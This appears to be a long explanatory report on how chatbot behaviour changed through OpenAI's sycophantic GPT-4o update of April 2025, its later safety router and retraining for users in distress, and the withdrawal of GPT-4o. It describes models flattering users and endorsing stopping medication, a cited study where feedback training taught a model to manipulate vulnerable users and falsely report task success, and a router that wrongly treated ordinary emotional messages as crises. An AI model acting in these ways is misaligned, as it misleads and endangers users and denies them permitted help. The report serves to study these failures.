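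He and his colleagues propose remedies that include gradual changes and continued access to earlier versions. Access to earlier versions suits a change of tone or a clumsy new model, but not a safety limit, because the old version still has the behaviour that the company wanted to stop. Replika could bring erotic role-play back for adults, but Character.AI could not offer a 15-year-old the old unrestricted chat without abandoning its reason for the ban. Gradual reduction, exported conversations, a farewell conversation and links to mental-health support do not conflict with a safety limit. The company offered no practical help in 22 of the 30 events that Do and colleagues examined.

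## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: how an update passed its tests and was withdrawn

Luka intended to change Replika's behaviour when it removed erotic role-play, whereas OpenAI changed ChatGPT's by mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version flattered users and approved of even their bad ideas. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to please or agree with a user at the expense of truth or good judgement. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on 29 April. On 2 May it published a longer one, which explains how the company builds and approves its updates.

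### From many candidates to one

Engineers make many small changes to the training process, such as using fresher data or a new reward signal, and test each one separately. They then combine the promising changes in a single model and evaluate it for release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the April update started as many versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. OpenAI tried the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests on some of its users. These users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

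The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret because people also give one to pleasant replies that are wrong. User preferences already had some influence on training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to GPT-4o on their choices.

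Before release, OpenAI put the finished model through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it can detect | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts | Changes in mathematics, coding, chat or personality for which a test exists | Generally good |
| Hands-on trials by experienced staff | Odd manner or poor judgement that no test covers | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
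| Safety evaluations | Mostly help given to malicious users, but also bad answers about suicide or health | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version | Changes in ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it and returned more often |

When a new model may be far more capable than earlier ones, OpenAI also checks whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and has people attack it to find weaknesses. Those checks would not have helped with the flattery, because the users it harmed were not attacking the model.

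### Why the release went ahead

The model scored well, but some of OpenAI's testers felt uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because users in the trial had liked it, and within a week said that was the wrong decision.

The accounts differ on how clearly the testers had warned the company. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees told them the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal test reports. In either case, people had noticed the problem before the release, and no procedure required anyone to act on it.

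The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the release process included no test for it. OpenAI had research projects on related matters, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet turned them into release tests. Without a sycophancy score, nobody could set a threshold for stopping a release, and testers had only an impression to weigh against several favourable measurements. A method for building such a test already existed, since Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

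To stop the April update, OpenAI would have needed both a measure of flattery and a rule that a poor score could delay a launch. It had evaluations of hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block releases.

The A/B test shared a weakness with the training, so it was not fully independent evidence. OpenAI had rewarded the model for earning a thumbs-up and then judged it partly by how often users gave one. If people like flattery, a model that learns to flatter scores well on both. Counting return visits has the same defect, since a user may come back to a chatbot because it agrees with her.

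### The weekend of the release

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. In the *Model Release Notes* that day, OpenAI described subtle changes that made the model "more proactive" and better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes. Neowin (2025) reported that OpenAI shared no new benchmark results because the improvements were hard to quantify. The Decoder noted at the time that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a better personality but conceded that the model "glazes too much", or praises people excessively.

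Users soon posted examples of the flattery. In one, according to VentureBeat (2025), a user jokingly proposed selling excrement on a stick, and ChatGPT called the plan genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised his clarity and self-trust. It also reassured people who wrote that they had stopped taking their medication, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*.

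The medication example shows why the update was an ethical change and not just an irritating change of tone. An assistant can sympathize with someone about a drug's side effects without approving of their decision to stop taking it. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models designed around users' well-being, argues that training on approval teaches models to confuse the two. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had also encouraged impulsive actions. Willison, who had compared ChatGPT's system prompts, told Fortune (2025) that people might make important decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good.

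The screenshots do not show how common such answers were, because users posted the most absurd ones and had deliberately provoked some of them. Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a rate.

By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It edited the system prompt that night as a stopgap. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, later explained that prompts are too blunt a tool to teach a model to disagree gracefully. OpenAI began rolling back the update on Monday 28 April, and all users had the previous version by late Tuesday.

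That version, the late-March release called GG, was also sycophantic. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Altman's complaint on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed only the latest increase in flattery.

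Users had noticed this earlier increase too. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, describes warnings that spread on X over about ten days, and then a steep rise in complaints after the April update. This supports the criticism that the public found the fault before the company acted, although OpenAI's testers had sensed it first. OpenAI reacted quickly once complaints were widespread, but it had already made the wrong decision before the release.

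### How certain is the explanation?

In its first account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second account was more detailed and more cautious. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes, each beneficial on its own, "may have played a part" in the sycophancy when combined. It believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the new user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations, made the flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

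Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more simply that teams examined what had gone into HH and found that they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. OpenAI could have tested this by retraining the model without the thumbs signal and comparing the results, but neither account mentions such an experiment. The explanation is plausible and comes from the people best placed to know, but nobody outside the company can check how much each change contributed.

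### How reasonable rewards combine badly

The general mechanism is better understood than the particular case. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method of training a model on a reward learned from people's preferences. Training raises the reward while limiting how far the model may move from its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x* is proportional to

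*π*₀(*y*|*x*) × e^(*βr*(*x*, *y*)),

where *π*₀ is the probability before this training, *r* is the reward for the answer, and *β* measures how hard the training pushes. Answers with a high reward become more common and the others become rarer.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree or correct it. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer earns *g* more than every correcting one. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(*βg*). An invented example, with *β* = 1 and a model that agrees 20% of the time at the start, shows how harmless-looking adjustments can add up:

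| Reward signals in use | Advantage of agreeing, *g* | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | | 20% |
| Primary signal only | −1.0 | 8% |
| Primary signal and one adjustment worth +0.4 | −0.6 | 12% |
| Primary signal and three such adjustments | +0.2 | 23% |

An engineer who tests each adjustment separately sees agreement rise from 8% to 12%, which is easy to miss or to accept in return for a better model. With all three adjustments, the model agrees more often than it did before the training. An engineer can find this only by measuring how often the combined model agrees. OpenAI tested the combined model but did not measure this.

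Real rewards vary from answer to answer, so the effect also depends on how strong the training is. With gentle training, the average reward for agreeing decides whether agreement becomes more common. With stronger training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can outweigh the rest, so sycophancy may grow even though corrections score better on average. But a model that almost never agreed with the false belief before training changes little. In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that the models' behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried.

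They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep agreement with false beliefs from rising above its starting level. This remedy again depends on measuring agreement. It also covers only false beliefs, and a user's anger or impulsive plan may contain no false statement for the model to correct.

### When approval rises and conduct worsens

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation that training a model on thumbs-up ratings can make it harmful. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, talk to simulated users, and trained it on their positive and negative ratings over repeated rounds. Within a few rounds the model began to behave harmfully, while user satisfaction rose. In therapy-like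 conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement. When it failed to book a ticket, it learned to claim it had succeeded, because the user could not see the error and would have rated it lower for admitting one.

The researchers then set the share of vulnerable therapy users to only 2% and had the others reward good advice. The model learned to use descriptions of the users' character to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged harmful plans only in the vulnerable group. In an A/B test of such a model, 98% of users would notice nothing wrong and the rest would be pleased, so the average rating would go up.

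Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harm, and the descriptions of the vulnerable ones implied that they were gullible, so the study does not show how often real ratings have this effect. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, agreed that the company should have tested for sycophancy, but asked what the tests would have shown. The study helps answer his question, because the manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations helped somewhat, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

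ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 was crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, said people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant". A model that flattered more skilfully, or flattered only a few users, might have stayed in use much longer.

### An unusually open post-mortem

Willison had dismissed OpenAI's first account as "relatively thin", but he welcomed the second and compared it to a good step-by-step engineering report on a service outage. In it, OpenAI described the order of its checks, its own testers' doubts and its reasons for overruling them. Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests override those doubts.

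OpenAI did not publish the test results or how much weight it gave each reward signal. Its account also leaves out that return visits played a role in choosing HH and that the version it restored had faults. Hill and Valentino-DeVries made both facts public in their reporting seven months later.

### Did OpenAI keep its commitments?

OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with personality, deception, reliability or hallucination, even if A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of these problems was qualitative. It planned to add, in some cases, an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would test a model before release. It also promised to announce even subtle changes in advance and explain their known limitations.

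OpenAI had the missing metric by the time it released GPT-5 in August 2025. The company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of prompts, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The traffic figures are more persuasive because a model can learn to do well on the kind of prompts it trained on. OpenAI made both measurements itself. It added further evaluation sets with its October 2025 update on users in distress.

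Independent studies of later models point in the same direction. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that research by the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions. Reddit users still disagree about whether the flattery has gone, and a journalist's small trial for TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* gave a mixed result. ChatGPT agreed only in part when he asked it to agree that social media had made people happier, but answered "Broadly, yes" when he asked it to agree that social media had made them lonelier.

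It is harder to tell whether a bad score can now stop a release. The system card reports scores but does not give a level at which OpenAI would have held GPT-5 back. In June 2025 the company withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. OpenAI responded quickly to its own data, but only after the release, and the problem was not flattery. Commercial pressure also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

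No entry in the *Model Release Notes* up to August 2026 mentions an opt-in alpha phase. OpenAI had promised these phases only "in some cases", and it may have run some without listing them there.

OpenAI's record on announcements is better, though uneven. In August 2024 it introduced one GPT-4o update with the phrase "bug fixes and performance improvements" and admitted that it could not say exactly how the answers differed. By 2026 it was recording quite small changes in manner, noting in March, for instance, that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…". But it published these entries as the updates went out, so users had little or no warning. Two entries from June 2025 had sections on limitations, but the 2026 entries on tone had none.

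OpenAI also did not log at least one change when it happened. On 10 January 2026 it reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned before answering on two settings, and accidentally did the same on a third, called Extended. It logged these changes only on 4 February, when it restored the Extended setting. For more than three weeks, users who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it without notice.

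In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum after the rollback, one user asked for a simple change log and the option to postpone or decline an update. In its two accounts of the incident, OpenAI promised better update notes and a choice of personalities but offered no way to stay on the old version.

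## ChatGPT and users in distress, 2025: a router and a retrained model

In August 2025, after many users objected to the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI restored a menu that let paying ChatGPT users choose GPT-4o and other older models. It then made two changes to protect people in distress. In September it began testing a router that could send a message to another model, whichever model the user had chosen. On 3 October it replaced the default model, GPT-5 Instant, with a version retrained to recognise and respond to distress.

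### The case for acting quickly

That summer OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. A US lawsuit claims that ChatGPT contributed to a teenager's suicide, partly by offering help with a suicide note, according to heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics*.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, describes where ChatGPT's safeguards failed. They worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones, where ChatGPT might name a suicide hotline at the first mention of intent but, many messages later, give an answer that its training should have prevented. The classifiers that block dangerous answers sometimes underestimated how serious the content was. The safeguards also concentrated on self-harm and could miss other emergencies. In OpenAI's example, someone who has not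 slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might reinforce this belief by exploring it with curiosity. OpenAI was working on an update that would make the model explain the danger and recommend rest.

OpenAI could introduce the router before the retrained model because the router used existing models. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed safety rules more consistently than its faster chat models. The router could also help people who had chosen GPT-4o, who would benefit from a better GPT-5 only if they switched to it.

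### What OpenAI announced and what users found

OpenAI announced the router on 2 September in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) and said it would override the user's choice of model. About 25 days later, users noticed that a model they had not chosen was answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed the test in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

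| | Announcement of 2 September | Turley's statement in late September | Users' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress | "Sensitive and emotional topics" | Also praise, affection and questions about the chatbot's persona |
| Answering model | A reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking | A reasoning model or a GPT-5 designed for extra care | Often one labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety" |
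| Duration | Not stated | One message at a time | One subscriber could not switch back |
| Notice | Not mentioned | ChatGPT names the model when asked | A label on the finished answer, while the menu still shows the chosen model |

Lex (2025) reports the most detailed user test in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*. Lex examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT, using the technical data sent with each reply to identify which model had answered. The request "Distil that last reply for me" went to the selected GPT-5 model, but a version that began "That's amazing, Nexus", using Lex's name for the chatbot, went to gpt-5-chat-safety.

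Lex concluded that any emotional or personal message triggers the router, but 48 exchanges by one tester are far from enough to show that. The two requests differ in both the praise and the name, and Lex reports no repeated runs. Still, a single harmless message that triggered the router is enough to show that it did not act only on acute distress, which Turley had in effect already conceded. Lex's description of the router as undisclosed is only partly fair, because OpenAI had disclosed the plan, but not the starting date, the wider trigger or the separate model.

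### The limits of disclosure on request

Users who knew where to look could discover a switch between models without asking. Since August, hovering over ChatGPT's "Regenerate" button had shown which model wrote an answer, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reported. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a user describes seeing a label indicating that GPT-5 had answered while the menu still showed GPT-4o.

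Asking ChatGPT which model replied works less well. Someone in acute distress is unlikely to suspect a switch, and a user who does can ask only after she has read the answer. The router chooses a model for each message, so her question may go to a different model from the one that wrote the answer. Lex's results suggest that a question about the chatbot itself could even cause a switch.

The user also cannot tell from the model's name that the change happened because the software treated her message as sensitive, so she cannot point out a mistake or rephrase the message. She may conclude that the chatbot has turned cold, the reaction that De Freitas and colleagues had studied among Replika users.

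### Complaints from paying users

Subscribers objected that they were paying for a choice that OpenAI could override without telling them, and they could not turn the router off. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quotes one who complained of "silent overrides, secret safety routers" and said the model menu was now just for show. Nield compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on when there are no children in the house.

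The subscriber who could not switch back described the problem in *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*. OpenAI's support staff attributed it to the safety routing test, but the subscriber suspected a fault because the restricted model stayed on whatever the topic, although Turley had promised that the switch would be temporary. When the chat gives no explanation, users cannot tell whether the model is malfunctioning or following a policy.

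Users were still angry in November, when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1, the next version. The thread drew more than 1,200 comments, and The Decoder reported that the router was the biggest issue. Users said it reacted to harmless romantic language, fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons and complaints about work. Some neurodivergent users, who had relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts or to vent, said the changes made it harder to use. Many who asked for GPT-4o back said the newer models were cold or resembled a therapist straining to keep a distance.

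The people in that thread were mostly enthusiasts who follow every change, while most ChatGPT users never open the model menu. The complaints show which kinds of message could trigger a switch, but not how often this happened to ordinary users.

### How OpenAI retrained the default model

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes five steps behind the October update. The company first defined the kinds of harm it wanted to prevent, then looked for them in tests, real conversations and user research. Next, it had outside experts review its definitions and policies. It then retrained the model and changed the product around it, for example by adding break reminders. Finally, it measured the results and made further adjustments.

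The definitions became detailed guides that list the features of a sensitive conversation and describe good and bad answers. OpenAI used these guides to train the model and to score it. In the published example of a good answer to someone who says he prefers talking to AI, the chatbot thanks him, adds that it cannot replace other people, and asks what makes these conversations easier. When a frightened user believes that aircraft are inserting thoughts into his head, the chatbot tells him plainly that no aircraft can do this, then offers calming exercises and suggests people he could talk to.

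More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners, from a network of nearly 300 clinicians, took part in the retraining. They wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated different models' answers, or gave general advice. They influenced both what the model learned and how OpenAI judged it, though OpenAI made the final decisions. When OpenAI announced the router in early September, it had counted just over 90 contributors.

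OpenAI also changed its published rules, the Model Spec. It extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and added a section, "Respect real-world ties", that discourages language that could isolate users or make them emotionally dependent on the chatbot. OpenAI says the new section belongs to the highest level of the rules, which no developer or user can override. The company published these changes on 27 October, 24 days after it began releasing the retrained model, so users encountered the new behaviour before they could read the new rules. It described the changes as making longstanding goals more explicit.

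### Results on difficult test cases

OpenAI tested the August and October versions of GPT-5 Instant on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas and used language models to score the answers. In a separate comparison, psychiatrists and psychologists judged answers from the new model and GPT-4o. The sample sizes in the last column are numbers of answers.

| Area | Acceptable answers, August model | Acceptable answers, October model | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
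|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 39% (677 answers) |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% (630 answers) |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% (507 answers) |

The automated scores imply a much larger improvement than the clinicians saw. In the automated tests, the share of failures fell by 89% in psychosis and mania (from 73% to 8%), by 94% in emotional reliance and by 61% in self-harm. The clinicians saw reductions of 39% to 52%, although they compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model than the automated tests used as a baseline. OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If that is right, the clinicians should have seen the larger improvement.

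Part of the explanation is how OpenAI chose the cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the company built these tests around conversations its existing models had handled badly. The August model's low score therefore partly reflects this selection, and a different model with just as many faults in other places would have scored higher. The addendum also reports that failures fell by 44% and 47% on two existing self-harm tests. These reductions are close to the clinicians' figure for that area and are probably a better guide to the size of the improvement.

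The definition of a good answer matters as much as the choice of cases. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of answers, while two people who each approved half of the answers at random would agree 50% of the time. A score of 92% or 97% therefore measures how closely the model follows OpenAI's guides on questions where experts quite often disagree.

OpenAI does not report how many of GPT-4o's answers the clinicians found undesirable, so the 39% fall could mean a drop from 50% to about 31%, or from 5% to about 3%.

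OpenAI had described long conversations as a weakness in August, and it now estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in them on a new set of difficult cases. The retraining also affected topics far from mental health. Scores improved in 12 of the addendum's 13 categories of forbidden content, while the score for extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%. On a test of short factual questions, the rate of invented answers rose from 49% to 52%. Both declines in performance are small and may be noise.

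Outsiders cannot repeat the tests. Willison complained that OpenAI's later report on GPT-5.1 hardly explained what these benchmarks measure beyond their category names. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*, however, reports on an outside test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drug use to both GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and found GPT-5 more likely to give harmful answers. It may have tested the August version of GPT-5. If so, its result would not contradict the October scores, but it would cast doubt on OpenAI's earlier claim that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o.

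### Estimates from real conversations

OpenAI separately estimated how often these situations arise in actual use and how much less often the model now responds to them in ways that break its guides.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Estimated fall in answers that break the guides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
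| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

These falls are more relevant to ordinary users than the test scores, but the method behind them is less clear. OpenAI does not say whether it compared the two versions over the same period or on similar conversations. The figure for suicide also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the new model. OpenAI warns that because the signs are so rare, small changes in how it detects them could alter the estimates substantially.

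Press reports confused the two kinds of result. heise's *ChatGPT* applied the 27% and 92% to the 0.07% of users with signs of psychosis or mania, as if the August model had mishandled almost three quarters of their conversations. OpenAI had chosen the test cases to provoke failures and had warned against reading the scores this way. The Decoder wrote that, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT negatively affects well over a million people a week. OpenAI had only estimated how many users show signs of distress, whatever the cause.

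Even so, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, and 0.15% of them would be more than 1.35 million people. At that scale, delaying a working safeguard for a month can also harm people.

### Did OpenAI count the false alarms?

OpenAI has not published how often the router or the retrained model treated ordinary emotional conversations as crises. In a footnote to the October results, it accepts some false positives to find enough of the dangerous conversations, because they are so rare.

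The published test scores cannot fill this gap, because they measure only whether an answer avoids forbidden content. A model could score perfectly even if it answered every complaint about a bad day at work with a hotline number. To measure excessive caution, OpenAI would have needed to count how often the system intervened in a separate set of conversations that contained grief, anger, dark fiction and affection but no danger, the kinds of messages that users complained about.

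The company later came closer to such a test. In May 2026 it introduced safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that users had no meaningful preference between everyday answers written with and without these notes. But an average over everyday chats can miss a mistake that affects one conversation in a thousand, and it does not show how people react to being wrongly treated as suicidal.

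### Protection, notice and choice

Letting users turn the router off would have weakened its protection where OpenAI thought it most necessary. People strongly attached to GPT-4o had the most reason to turn it off, and OpenAI considered that model worse at recognising dependency. A user who believes that he is invincible is also a poor judge of whether he needs a safeguard. This is a serious argument against letting everyone opt out, though it depends on the detector rarely flagging users who don't need the safeguard.

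Telling users about a switch does not conflict with protecting them in the same way. OpenAI could have kept the switch compulsory while prominently labelling each switched answer and giving the reason. Anthropic later did something similar with its notices on Claude Opus 5. A frightened person might be upset by a message saying that software had classified them as being in crisis, but a neutral label with a link to an explanation would avoid much of that. OpenAI did not mention testing such a label in its announcements of the router.

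OpenAI had also promised adults more freedom. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica, under a policy of treating "adult users like adults" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). He added that the company would treat users in a mental health crisis very differently (Storyboard18, 2025, *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*). An adult's freedom therefore depends on whether the system correctly judges that they are not in crisis, and OpenAI has not published how often it gets this wrong.

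Some critics doubted OpenAI's motives. Psychiatric Times' *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (2025) welcomed the August admission but questioned its sincerity, given the company's record of putting profit before safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* pointed to a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that described interactions with real people as competition for ChatGPT. The October rules work against that commercial interest by directing users back to other people. But OpenAI still earns money from heavy use while deciding how much attachment is unhealthy, which is a good reason to want outside measurement.

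### Routing and disclosure up to late 2026

The retraining also changed where the router sent messages. From 3 October 2025, OpenAI sent sensitive messages from users of its faster models to the new GPT-5 Instant, which answered more quickly than GPT-5 Thinking and which OpenAI considered as good on such questions. It repeated that ChatGPT would name the model when asked. Yet in November, users who had chosen GPT-4o reported answers labelled "retried with 5.1 thinking mini", a small reasoning model. Either OpenAI had changed the destination again, or these messages had triggered something else, such as the second route The Decoder had reported in September, which appeared to handle requests for something possibly illegal. OpenAI's model release notes contain no further entry on safety routing up to the end of May 2026, so users could not look up which explanation was right.

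Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reported that in December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan. The change applied to the general router that OpenAI had introduced with GPT-5, and does not show that safety routing ended. In February 2026 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so subscribers could no longer choose the model they had most wanted to use without being rerouted.

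OpenAI added the new tests to its pre-release checks, so it can now see when a new model does worse. GPT-5.1 Instant scored slightly lower on mental health than the October model, but higher than the August one. OpenAI released it and reported the decline. *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, a review on the forum LessWrong, observed that handling of unsafe situations had changed far more between August and October, when the model's name stayed the same, than with the move to 5.1.

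Users gained a little more choice in May 2026. When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default, it let paying users keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months (Axios, *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal*, 2026). That month it also introduced Trusted Contact, which lets an adult name someone whom OpenAI may notify if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious concern (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI could now alert a friend or relative by mistake, but only if the user has signed up.

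The safety summaries are harder for users to see. In OpenAI's tests, they improved safe responses across separate conversations by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. They averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns, but its announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct them.

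The model name displayed with an answer does not settle the matter either, because it can be wrong. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a 2026 forum thread, one user reported that the phone app attributed a message to GPT-5.5 while the website attributed the same message to GPT-5.4. Nothing in the complaint connects this to safety routing.

With GPT-6 Astra, released to a limited group in September 2026, OpenAI used a more visible intervention for a different risk. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, if monitoring suggests that the model has misunderstood its instructions during a task, ChatGPT may pause or stop the conversation so that the user can review it and decide how to proceed.

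## The withdrawal of GPT-4o, 2025–2026: did users describe the change correctly?

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it replaced one model with another, so the change was not a conscience patch. But many users described it in moral and emotional terms, saying the newer models were cold or had lost their empathy. Researchers later measured some of these qualities, so users' accounts can be compared with test results.

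### Withdrawn, restored and withdrawn again

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the menu at the same time, and within hours users were protesting on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that during the launch presentation OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Within days the company brought the model back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

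On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could use it until 3 April in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task. Existing conversations continued with newer models.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the timing: it had improved the personality of the newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that percentage covers all ChatGPT users, it understates the demand, because free users could not choose GPT-4o. If half of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users used it on a given day, 0.1% of them would still be 450,000 people.

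Developers had a different timetable. They use OpenAI's models through the API, which lets their own software send requests. There, a model called chatgpt-4o-latest was updated to match the version in ChatGPT, while other versions of GPT-4o carried a date and stayed fixed. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that OpenAI gave developers about three months' notice that chatgpt-4o-latest would close in mid-February 2026. The newest fixed version dates from November 2024. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to bring its later improvements to a dated version, but Wu found that it never released one. The GPT-4o that ChatGPT users lost on 13 February therefore became unavailable to developers four days later, although older versions remained.

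### Work, companionship and choice

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first protest. Lai collected public English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025 and obtained 1,482 distinct posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read all the posts, developed ten categories, and applied them to every post. About 59% of the posts fitted none of the categories.

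About 13% of the posts described depending on GPT-4o for work. These users had spent time learning how it responded and had built routines around its answers. One, who called the model a partner in a creative business, described losing it without notice as a huge blow. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a friend, companion or source of comfort. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", even though ChatGPT was still available. About 6% of the posts expressed both kinds of dependence.

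Lai then examined how these complaints became a collective protest. Lai used lists of words and phrases to score how strongly each post described a loss of choice, and separate lists to identify posts about users' rights and posts about grief or betrayal.

| Loss of choice in the post | Number of posts | Posts about rights | Posts about grief or betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent or only implied | 1,410 | 14.9% | 13.6% |
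| Stated outright | 41 | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Described as coercion, with words such as "forced" | 31 | 51.6% | 12.9% |

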